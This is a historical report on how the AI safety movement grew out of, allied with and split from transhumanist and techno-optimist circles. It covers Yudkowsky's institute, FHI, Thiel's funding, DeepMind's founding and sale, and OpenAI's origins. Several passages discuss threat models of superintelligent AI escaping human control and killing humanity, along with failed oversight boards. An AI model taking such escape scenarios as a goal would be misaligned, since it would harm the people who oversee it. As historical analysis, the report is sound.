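# Alliances between AI safety and techno-optimist movements: how they formed, what they did and what they cost

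## Where the two movements came from and how they parted

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. Its concerns range from faulty medical software to automated weapons, but this report is about the branch that deals with the risk that people lose control of AI systems more capable than they are, and that humanity dies out as a result. Most of the first people to work on that risk full time came from small groups that looked forward to superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any person at nearly everything. Few of them were critics of technology, and some had set out to build a superintelligence themselves.

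Those groups overlapped, and outsiders often treated them as one. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and current human intelligence. Extropianism was a libertarian, strongly optimistic form of transhumanism that took shape in the late 1980s. Singularitarians held that machine superintelligence, whose arrival they called "the Singularity", was coming and that people should work to bring it about well. The term "techno-optimist movements" covers groups that see faster technological progress as the main route to human good, including all of these and the accelerationists of the 2020s.

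The AI safety movement's early techno-optimist allies were transhumanists and technology investors, and its ties with them go back to the 1990s. An alliance can seem absurd now because the loudest techno-optimists in AI since about 2023 have been the effective accelerationists, or e/acc, an online movement that wants AI built as fast as possible and opposes AI safety advocates. But e/acc dates from 2022 and opposed them from the start.

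### The extropian list

Max More, a British-born philosopher, and Tom Bell launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and an institute and an email list grew up around it in the early 1990s. More's statement of extropian principles included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism". Subscribers argued about life extension, private digital money, molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and uploading minds into computers. The list was small, and its regulars included the economist Robin Hanson, the Swedish researchers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American teenager who never went to college.

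Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, described how he found his vocation. He was reading a book by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge when he came to a sentence predicting that history would reach a point where extrapolation fails, and he knew at once what he would do with his life. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace Vinge's idea to the statistician I. J. Good. Good observed in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an intelligence explosion, and attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge in 1993 counted human extinction among the possible outcomes. The young Yudkowsky focused on the promise of the idea, although its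 founding texts also raised the danger.

His first well-known essay, *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), opens with a piece of arithmetic. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and suppose machines as able as the researchers take over that work. The first doubling takes two years. The machines now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes 4, so on paper the growth becomes infinite within four years. (Real hardware would hit physical limits long before that, but the essay conveys why a believer might feel that little else was worth doing.)

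By the time of the 1998 post, he thought large parts of that essay were wrong. He had been sure that the "Powers" beyond the Singularity would be ethical and that this guaranteed his own survival. He still expected them to be ethical, but he now accepted that they might take people apart for spare atoms if efficiency required it. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity barely changed as the probabilities of such outcomes moved between 0% and 90%, because humanity would die some day anyway and might as well die giving birth to something greater.

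That post shows that Yudkowsky knew for about four years that superintelligence might kill everyone before he changed course. Knowing the risk did not, by itself, turn a techno-optimist into a safety advocate.

What kept him going was partly a philosophical argument, which he made around 1997 and took apart eleven years later. In September 2008 he published a run of blog posts about his early errors, and the website Read the Sequences reprints them. He reconstructs the argument in Read the Sequences' *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others. The expected value of building a superintelligence is then

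*p* × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0,

and the expected value of any other course has the same second term. Those terms cancel, so a rational person can act as though life has meaning. Philosophers have failed for some 2,500 years to find out what the meaning is. A superintelligence could find out, so the right thing is to build one. Anybody who objected that it would wipe out humanity was either claiming that wiping out humanity was right, or claiming that nothing was right, in which case the objection had no force.

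Cancelling the terms is harmless enough, though the older Yudkowsky notes that it doesn't depend on the value being zero. If every outcome were worth 100, that case would drop out too. His serious mistake was an unwritten assumption that a mind able to work out what is right would have to do it. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, on Read the Sequences, he describes his younger self as confusing an argument that compels every possible mind with what people mean by "right". Bostrom later named the opposite view the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Much of the case for AI safety rests on this thesis, because without it a builder could make a machine intelligent and rely on it to become good.

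### An institute to bring the Singularity about

Yudkowsky already wanted AI developed at full speed when a quarrel among technophiles gave him a second reason. According to Read the Sequences' *Raised in Technophilia*, in 1997 or 1998 he lost patience with people who thought that defence against nanotechnology would be easy. He pointed out that diamond walls do not stop a nuclear weapon. By the end of the debate he had noticed for the first time that intelligent life on Earth might not survive, and he concluded that AI had to come sooner, before nanoweapons. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: purpose of AIs*, told the extropians that the point of AI was to end human history "before it gets ugly".

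At about the same time, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed a "seed AI" in *The Plan to Singularity*. This program would start out less intelligent than a person but repeatedly rewrite and improve itself until it passed human ability. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Volunteers would write the core software in the open, as volunteers had done with Linux. Businesses would use it to make programming cheaper, and the profits would attract an industry. A nonprofit called the Singularity Institute would pay for the prototype and later for the final stage.

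Much of Yudkowsky's plan concerns allies. He thought the easiest path required rich believers in Silicon Valley, executives who did not mind AI, and politicians who left it alone. Nonprofits typically get 80% of their money from a few large donors, so he expected Silicon Valley millionaires to become the main source of funds in the long run. He wanted supporters to resist regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed. If the laws were bad enough, the project might have to move to Australia or even China. The plan to seek money from the technology industry therefore predates the safety mission. Its purpose was to speed up AI, which Yudkowsky still considered the safe choice.

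On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided its first funding. On its tax filings for 2000 to 2006, the institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field. Burden et al. also describe its first mission as building safe advanced AI. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI that acts benevolently towards people, and in June 2001 he published a book-length design for one. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out features that would make a mind's goals benevolent and discussed how far its psychology would differ from a human's.

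The institute's filings make it look like a safety organisation from the beginning, but its founder remembers it differently. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, on Read the Sequences, he writes that until 2000 the whole idea had been to get any superintelligence as fast as possible, by any method that looked as if it might work. In 2001 he saw Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless and the machine did not discover morality for itself. He dropped the open-source project but was still in a hurry, and planned for the institute to start coding as soon as it had the money. The filings and his recollections are consistent if "Friendly" described what the institute hoped to build, while the urge to build at once came from his earlier outlook.

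### Yudkowsky's change of mind

The break came from a change in how Yudkowsky pictured intelligence. In Read the Sequences' *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls that in 2002 he still thought of two sources of clever designs, human foresight and natural selection, as opposites. Then he tried to write a science fiction story about a third, a mindless physical effect that forced events towards a fixed outcome. Comparing the three, he saw that each squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

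The general idea removed the last support for the 1997 argument. A process of this kind contains a model that links actions to outcomes and a function that ranks the outcomes. With a different function, the same process would steer the world somewhere else just as skilfully, because nothing in it searches for moral truth. When he reconsidered his old design, he concluded that it would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use, and that humanity would have died to no purpose.

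Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, on Read the Sequences, that late in 2002 he knew he had to stop: "My childhood technophilia finally broke." He had always argued that a slower project would lose to a more careless one. He now thought that being better than his rivals was no protection, because the problem was equally hard however well they did. Stopping was difficult, he says, because people trying to build general AI were taken seriously only if they had code or were ready to write some once they had funding. Anyone who said "I'm not ready" lost standing at once. An alliance can keep people on a course through the same kind of pressure, even if no donor tells them to stay on it.

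Yudkowsky wrote these confessions six years after the event to teach readers a lesson about clear thinking, and he admits that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years. His before-and-after story may be tidier than what happened, but the documents of 1998 to 2000 survive and support what he says about his earlier views. The date of the institute's change is much less certain. It altered its official mission in 2007. A later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, with no mention of building anything. Burden et al. conclude that the institute moved from hastening advanced AI to making it safe, but that nobody can say exactly when.

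In 2008 Yudkowsky still wanted superintelligence. He still thought the technophiles were right about most of the harm that regulation does, and he still meant to build a Friendly AI once he knew how. But he had changed his mind about the order of work and now thought safety had to be solved first. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, argued against this order in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a post on the forum LessWrong. Legg argued that a group that tries to solve safety without a concrete design for a general AI will probably miss important things. He also argued that solving safety will take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insists on solving safety first will not be the one that builds it, and its work is then unlikely to affect the future.

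Yudkowsky answered that making an AI do the right thing depended on what kind of AI one built, so safety was not a separate problem to put first or second. He said that safety ruled out large classes of design. He had heard the argument about racing rivals from people who could not answer the basic problems he had already found. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that arriving sooner was pointless unless one knew that the plan would end well.

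Both sides were partly right. Legg was right that influence over AI belongs largely to those who build it, and his first point has held up, since most safety research now consists of experiments on actual systems. But any group that thinks it is more careful than its competitors can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, they all speed up. Safety-minded founders later used versions of it repeatedly.

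### The Singularity Summits

The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and ran a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. The first was held at Stanford University, which helped organise it. Peter Thiel, who had co-founded PayPal and made the first outside investment in Facebook, helped fund it. He was the kind of donor the 1999 plan had called for. He and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype, became among the main funders of early AI safety.

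The speakers at the 2006 Summit held a wide range of views. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who would make the Singularity famous and predicted it for 2045, spoke alongside Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Thiel, Max More and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. The organisers also invited doubters, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. A San Francisco Chronicle reporter described the event as a coming-out party for transhumanism. Later Summits moved between the Bay Area and New York and included more academic speakers, such as the philosopher David Chalmers in 2009 and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in 2012.

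This was a great deal of attention for an institute that, as late as 2011, worked out of four apartments in Berkeley. The Summits put a handful of self-taught researchers on a stage with professors and famous inventors, before an audience that included wealthy people. They also led to introductions, one of which preceded Thiel's investment in DeepMind. It is less clear what they did for the institute's message, because Kurzweil, the most famous man on the programme, held the opposite view. He expected people to master strong AI and merge with it. Listeners could easily miss the difference. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer recalls that a 2008 conversation with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

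### Bostrom, Oxford and two younger movements

Bostrom came from the same circles, but in 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give transhumanism a more academic and less libertarian home than the extropians offered. He wrote about extinction early, and for some years he too saw AI as a remedy. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, quotes a 2002 passage in which he names superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting" because it could reduce many other threats, although it had dangers of its own. ("Grey goo" is the runaway nanotechnology that worried Yudkowsky.) The view that AI should arrive before nanotechnology was evidently common in these circles.

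In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), who worked there, credits its existence to the author and businessman James Martin, who supplied the initial funding. FHI's early work clearly reflected its transhumanist roots. Its first big project, funded by the European Union, examined the ethics of human enhancement, and another drew up a road map for copying a brain into a computer. Besides Bostrom, the institute had three salaried researchers, who took on some less relevant topics to pay the bills.

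AI became the main subject only later, and partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk. It hired technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The chapter appeared in 2014 as *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller and won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Two former subscribers to the extropian list now each led a small institute focused on the dangers of AI, one in Berkeley and one in Oxford. The Oxford institute had its university's reputation to draw on and needed Thiel much less.

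FHI also helped to start the rationalist community, a network of people concerned with clear reasoning and AI risk that grew up around two blogs. FHI launched the first, Overcoming Bias, as a group blog in November 2006. Hanson, an FHI research associate, and Yudkowsky both wrote for it, and Yudkowsky's confessions of 2008 first appeared there. The second, LessWrong, opened in 2009 with Yudkowsky's posts as its initial material. Readers who came for essays on probability and bias found the case for worrying about AI among them.

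Effective altruism also began in Oxford. Its founders asked how to do the most good per unit of money or time, and at first they recommended malaria nets and treatments for parasitic worms. In 2009 Toby Ord, who worked at FHI, and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, started the charity pledge Giving What We Can. Many in the movement came to think that preventing extinction would do even more good, because it protects everyone who might live later. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and soon became one of its largest funders.

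### The parting

The Berkeley institute made the first visible break. In December 2012 it sold its name, its web address and the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a teaching venture that Kurzweil had co-founded, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. *Timeline of AI safety* describes 2000 to 2012 as a period of close ties with transhumanism and the years from 2013 as one of separation. That seems right for ideas and public presentation, but it is less true of funding. Rising cryptocurrency prices led to a wave of donations to MIRI in 2017, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the Ethereum currency, gave it several million dollars. These donors had made their money in a techno-optimist industry, though few of them wanted AI developed as fast as possible.

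Thiel's own giving to the field seems to have stopped in 2015, according to the same chronology. His public hostility came later and went further than most. In lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, which newspapers reported from recordings, he suggested that a modern Antichrist would be a Luddite bent on stopping all science, and named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. Yudkowsky's position had also changed a great deal. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it now put policy and public communication first, and it called for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. That was more than eight years after Thiel's last known gift, so the call for a halt cannot have ended his support. Open Philanthropy's arrival in 2016 probably made it easier for the field to do without his money.

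Effective accelerationism, a new kind of techno-optimism, began in 2022 among pseudonymous Twitter accounts. The best known, "Beff Jezos", belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The movement's name mocks effective altruism. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Under the heading "The Enemy", he lists "existential risk", the usual term for threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, among the slogans of a campaign against technology, along with the precautionary principle and "tech ethics". Andreessen argues that slowing AI causes preventable deaths, which he calls a form of murder. He ends with a list of patron saints that includes Beff Jezos and Ray Kurzweil.

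The extropians would have recognized Andreessen's argument about delay, and Yudkowsky has never wholly given it up. In *Raised in Technophilia* he cites an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by blocking harmful medicines and causes between 20,000 and 120,000 by delaying good ones. On those figures, caution about drugs causes at least four times as many casualties as it prevents. Yudkowsky accepts that lesson for drugs but no longer thinks it applies to AI. A bad drug harms some of the people who take it, and the survivors learn from it and make the next one better. If a superintelligence with the wrong goals kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from the mistake, and no later benefit can make up for it.

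The two movements parted mainly over whether society is too cautious about AI. People who had agreed that it was too cautious about nuclear power and new drugs, and that committees make poor decisions, came to disagree about this. Those who think AI is another case of excessive caution see safety advocates as the latest in a long line of people frightened by new technology. People who reject that view can still be techno-optimists about nearly everything else, and many safety researchers are.

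### Four kinds of tie

The word "alliance" covers several relations that need separate treatment, since they can have quite different effects.

**Shared origin** means people on the two sides came out of the same circles and read the same books, as Yudkowsky and More did. **Shared money** means one donor or investor funds both safety work and faster AI, as Thiel did when he supported the institute and then DeepMind. **Shared staff** means people move between safety organisations and the groups or companies that want AI built, or work for both at once. **Political alliance** means the two sides ask governments for the same things, or vouch for each other to officials. There was little political alliance before 2013, mainly because no government was paying attention. Yudkowsky's plan to resist regulation, made when he still favoured faster AI, is about the closest example in the early record.

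A shared origin is the easiest tie to show, but it is the weakest evidence that one person influenced another. Someone who finds Good's argument convincing has a reason both to fear the first superintelligence and to want to own it. The same book can therefore lead one reader to become a safety researcher and another to found a company, even if the two never meet. If the institute had never held a Summit, some readers of Vinge would presumably still have started AI companies. Transfers of money and staff are better evidence because they have dates and amounts, and one can look at what the recipient did next.

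This report judges gains and losses by AI safety's own purpose. The earlier arrival of powerful AI therefore counts as a loss, though an accelerationist would call it a gain, because it leaves less time to learn how to control such systems. Safety also loses when researchers or money that would have gone to it go into capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, or when able people and officials avoid the field because of the groups associated with it. Some critics group transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists together under the label TESCREAL. The gains are the researchers, funds and institutions that safety work would not otherwise have had, and any influence that changed what companies and governments did.

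The measure of each tie is its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This is fairly clear for Thiel's backing of Yudkowsky's institute in 2006. Hardly anyone else with his means would have funded it, so most of what it did with his money counts as a benefit of the tie. The effect of an investment in an AI company is harder to judge, because it depends on who else was ready to invest.

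## DeepMind: from a futurist conference to a funded company

DeepMind was the first company to raise money to build AI from the circle around Yudkowsky's institute. Three men founded it in London in 2010: Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed video games; Shane Legg, a theorist of machine intelligence; and Mustafa Suleyman, the most practically minded of the three. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.

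*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) tells the company's history, drawing on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and on interviews with his rivals and critics, including Suleyman, who has fallen out with him. Two reviewers for The Wire admired the book but thought Mallaby's liking for Hassabis sometimes turned into advocacy. Readers can compare his account with *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which covered many of the same events for the New York Times after its reporters spoke to more than 80 people in the industry.

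### Legg's forecast and Hassabis's plan

Legg was the founder with roots in the futurist scene. The blog Millicosm's review of Mallaby's book describes Legg as Hassabis's link to Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Marcus Hutter, who had supervised Legg's doctorate. Legg's 2008 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, built on a measure that he and Hutter had devised. It scores an agent by how well it achieves goals across every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. The score doesn't depend on whether the goals are good, and Legg ended the thesis with a warning about how dangerous a very high-scoring agent might be. In a 2011 interview with LessWrong, he ranked AI first among the century's risks, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

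By then he was helping to build it. DeepMind in effect put into practice his 2008 argument to Yudkowsky against solving safety first.

Mallaby traces DeepMind's founding to a talk that Legg gave in 2009. He describes a video of it in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, an interview with Ferriss. Legg explains that better algorithms, more data and faster computers will bring superintelligence by about 2030, then adds, smiling, that it may threaten people and escape their control. When somebody in the audience asks how to stop it, Legg repeats the question and giggles. Mallaby thinks people laugh at the idea of annihilation because it is absurd. In Executive Functions' *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, he calls the talk a safety lecture and says that Legg and Hassabis bonded over it. By his own description, though, most of the talk was about progress, and Legg raised the danger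 near the end, without offering a remedy.

Hassabis came to AI differently. He was once the second-best chess player in the world under 14, and he had wanted to build a thinking machine since he was about 17. *Book review* on LessWrong quotes Mallaby's remark that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", though he shared its belief in what Bostrom called a singleton, which here meant a single project that would develop superintelligence with no rival close enough to hurry it. Hassabis pictured an elite group of scientists at a secluded site, like the Manhattan Project.

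If a careful team has to build advanced AI first, then starting that team is a safety measure. Metz and colleagues report that DeepMind's founders believed their grasp of the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world. Suleyman told them he saw no contradiction, since the aim was to reduce the technology's harms while keeping its benefits. But the plan depended on DeepMind staying well ahead, and it left the company few alternatives if competitors emerged.

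### The Summit and Thiel's money

Few investors would listen to Hassabis. In Versolexis' *Why AGI Is Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution*, he recalls that in 2010 almost nobody worked on AI and everyone thought it was a dead end. The closest he had come to a real backer was David Gammon, a financier who later told Mallaby that AGI had a religious side because building it meant finding God's algorithm.

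Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit in San Francisco that August, where Hassabis gave a talk on approaches to building AGI. Legg introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced him to Thiel.

The pitch began at a party in Thiel's town house. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and had prepared for the meeting for a year. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) recounts that he talked about the bishop and the knight, which players value equally although their strengths are quite different. Thiel asked the founders back the next day. He and his venture firm, Founders Fund, agreed to invest £1.4 million, about $2.25 million at the time. Mallaby rounds this to $2 million and puts the valuation at $4 million, which gave the firm half the company.

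Hassabis said in 2017 that Thiel made up his mind in the first meeting, apart from some doubts about London. In Mallaby's account, however, Thiel was interested but kept his distance, his partners thought London was too remote, and Luke Nosek, a colleague from PayPal, had to push the deal through. Nosek had championed the firm's investment in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and was looking for the next Musk. He offered to fly to London for board meetings. The firm's rules allowed one enthusiastic partner to carry a deal that the others found strange, because Thiel thought that choosing investments by vote would fill the portfolio with start-ups nobody objected to.

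Neither man seems to have invested for the sake of safety. Thiel told Mallaby that he saw Hassabis as a missionary who had one company in him. Like the safety movement, Thiel took AGI seriously, and he had been funding Yudkowsky's institute since at least 2006. Yudkowsky's role is odder, because he had thought for years that nobody should build AGI before solving safety, yet he introduced DeepMind's founders to their first large investor. The three founders had no product in 2010 and may not have seemed like much of a threat.

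### Builders and watchers

Tallinn's investment fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Accounts of DeepMind often name him beside Thiel as its original funder, but Tallinn has corrected this, saying he took no part in the first round.

Musk became involved about two years after Thiel. He met Hassabis at a conference organised by Thiel's fund and invited him to SpaceX. Over lunch in the cafeteria, Musk said that a colony on Mars would let people escape the dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that it would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow them there, which Musk had not considered. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk soon bought a stake in DeepMind to be closer to the technology, breaking his informal rule against investing in companies he did not run.

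DeepMind's early shareholders wanted different things. Nosek wanted the company to succeed, and so did Thiel for a time. Musk wanted to keep an eye on AI, which he had recently come to fear. Tallinn probably had a similar motive, since he was funding a good part of the early safety field, although he also stood to profit. Their money funded the same work regardless of motive. Watching a company helps safety only if the investor can change what it does or learns something that others can act on. With a 1% stake, Tallinn could ask questions and offer advice, but he could not have outvoted anyone.

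The investors who backed DeepMind to build AGI lost interest before those who invested to keep watch on it. As the rounds grew, the other partners at Founders Fund asked what DeepMind's product would be. The question exasperated Hassabis, who thought it missed the point because AGI would transform or replace every product. Nosek kept promising that the fund would lead the next round, but it pulled out of leading the third at the last minute, though it still put in some money. According to *Book review*, Thiel had given up on investing further by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The two accounts could both be true if the fund made a smaller investment for Nosek's sake after Thiel had lost interest.

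The complaint "too mainstream", which the reviewer finds bizarre for 2012, is less strange given that autumn's news. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two students had published a neural network that recognised everyday objects with startling accuracy. They then auctioned themselves to technology companies, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. A man who made his money from ideas that others rejected could reasonably have thought that the bargain was gone. Neither explanation of his withdrawal involves danger.

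### The sale to Google

DeepMind had also bid in that auction but dropped out early. It now had to pay salaries in a market where Google and Baidu were bidding more than $40 million for three people. Hassabis was spending half his time in California looking for money, and he hated it. He had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he believed was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous, but he now decided to sell.

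Hassabis and his co-founders set two conditions for a sale. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI it built. Google offered $650 million. Metz and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but would not accept the conditions. Mallaby writes that Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg thought AI was no more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis may well have had both reasons. If Metz and colleagues are right, the founders gave up money to get the conditions, which is good evidence that they meant them.

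Musk also tried to buy the company in early 2014. According to *Book review*, Hassabis chose Google chiefly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power, while it was doubtful that Musk could raise the money without Thiel. The reviewer adds that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent company could raise enough money, though with difficulty.

Musk, who had invested in DeepMind to keep watch on it, was partly responsible for Google's interest. He had boasted of his stake to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. Page saw a demonstration of DeepMind's software learning to play old Atari games and wanted to buy the company. Google spent close to $10 billion on DeepMind's research over the next decade, by Mallaby's estimate, more than 4,000 times what Thiel's firm had first invested.

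### What depended on the safety network

People sometimes say that the AI safety network made DeepMind possible. That is truer of some steps than of others.

The futurist scene contributed to the founders' partnership, since Legg's forecasts grew out of it and he brought them to London. But Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens and would surely have tried with someone else.

Hassabis met Thiel through the network. The institute's founder introduced them at the institute's conference, and Thiel was one of its main donors. Hassabis might have reached Thiel without the network, since he had already chosen him and spent a year preparing, and a persistent founder can usually find some way to meet a venture capitalist. But as a stranger with no product who refused to move to California, he might not have got such a friendly hearing.

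The first £1.4 million would have been the hardest thing for DeepMind to get elsewhere. Venture capitalists had laughed at the idea, and Gammon, the nearest alternative, had not provided the money. Mallaby thinks Hassabis would gladly have built AGI at a university but could not have done it there. But the sum was small for a rich investor, and Hassabis needed only one to say yes. Few people in 2010 were both rich and convinced that AGI was worth a bet, and a conference about the Singularity was a sensible place to look for one.

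Most of the later money could have come from elsewhere. Tallinn's 1% stake was too small to have decided anything, and Musk's share apparently was too. From late 2012 Google, Microsoft and Baidu were bidding against each other for AI researchers, and Facebook soon wanted to buy DeepMind itself. If the founders had failed to raise money in 2010, they could probably have raised it by 2013 on the strength of Hinton's results. In that case, the network's help saved the company perhaps two or three years.

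*Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Hassabis told a London audience he had expected DeepMind to have the field to itself for its first four or five years. If DeepMind had started in 2013, it would have lost most of that lead and had to compete for staff with companies that were by then paying millions for individual researchers.

"Safety network" is also a loose name for the people involved. Yudkowsky made an introduction, and Legg brought the contacts. The money came from a venture firm that wanted a large return, and the partner who fought for the investment was in love with the founder. Safety advocates supplied the trust between the two sides, which required no sacrifice from them at the time and gave them no claim on the company afterwards.

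### The safety conditions after the sale

The sale ended whatever influence the worried investors had as shareholders, because Google bought the whole company. What remained was the founders' two conditions.

The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Suleyman had pressed Google hardest for the board, and Hassabis had hoped to bring powerful outsiders into the oversight of AGI. Hassabis had invited Musk to join, partly to soothe him after the failed bid, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also attended. Before the end of the year Musk had helped found OpenAI to build AGI in competition with DeepMind, and Hoffman later sat on its board. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis felt that they had listened to DeepMind's plans in confidence and then used those plans against him.

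According to Mallaby, Hassabis tried again between 2016 and 2019 through a secret campaign called Project Mario, in which he pressed Google's leaders to accept an independent safety board. DeepMind also appointed a panel of outside reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals, and Hassabis hoped that an international body, like the physics laboratory CERN, would oversee the last steps towards AGI. The Wire's reviewers count both among the many failures described in Mallaby's book. According to the Millicosm review, DeepMind has no oversight committee today, and Google has absorbed it completely.

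The founders' bargaining position largely explains this. In 2013 they had more than one potential buyer, so they could demand terms. Once Google owned the company, they could threaten to resign or appeal to Google's good will, but neither would give an outsider the power to veto Google's decisions. An independent board would have needed legal authority over a project on which Google was spending nearly a billion dollars a year. Google had little reason to grant that authority, and the former shareholders, who might have insisted on it, had already sold their shares.

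The founders' other condition, a ban on military use, was also no longer in force by July 2026, twelve years after the sale. According to the blog post *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Google had by then agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for nearly anything the government wanted, including autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, a researcher who had tried to prevent the agreement, resigned.

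Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby. Mallaby adds that competition, which now includes China, makes it very hard for one company to slow down alone.

Hassabis has been gentler with himself in public. At the London event in April 2026 he spoke of a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI "safely over the line" mattered far more than the commercial race. He promised to try, but said that DeepMind was now "only one actor", with five or six other leading labs besides the Chinese ones. In a conversation published that June (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026), the interviewer asked him what had and had not gone to plan since 2010. He began by saying that the broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps", but he also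 worried about a race to the bottom among the top labs. He comes close to admitting that the singleton plan failed, though he attributes the failure to the competition rather than to anything DeepMind did.

His proposals have changed accordingly. In July 2026 he called for an outside body to set AI standards (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). He wanted it to sit inside the US government, have authority over every company that trains frontier models, and be designed similarly to FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Unlike each of DeepMind's own schemes, such a regulator would at least not depend on the consent of a lab's owner.

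Hassabis told Mallaby that he would try to be in the room where people make the decisions. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that in August 2026 he gave up running Google DeepMind and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In his message to staff, included in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he explained that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture" and to influence what was coming. He can still take part in major decisions, but someone else now decides from day to day what the lab builds.

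## OpenAI: fear of a rival as a reason to build

Hassabis had wanted a single careful project, free of pressure from close rivals. By 2015 that project belonged to Google, and several people who shared his worries about superintelligence had come to fear it. They founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, so that Google would not be alone in developing superintelligence. The safety network gave OpenAI's founders their reason to start, whereas it had mostly provided DeepMind with an introduction to an investor.

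### A book, a conference and $10 million

Musk and Sam Altman led the effort. Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley firm that invests in very young companies. Both men read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* soon after it came out in 2014. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in a second post he called for regulation.

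Bostrom's book can lead a worried reader either to try to build superintelligence first or to collaborate with rivals. He argues that unless research in general stops, people will eventually develop every important technology that is possible. He also thinks that the first project to reach superintelligence may gain a lead nobody can overturn. A reader who considers only these two claims may well decide to try to be first. But Bostrom also warns that when several teams are close together in a race, each has a reason to skimp on safety, because the careful team loses. He therefore wanted projects to collaborate.

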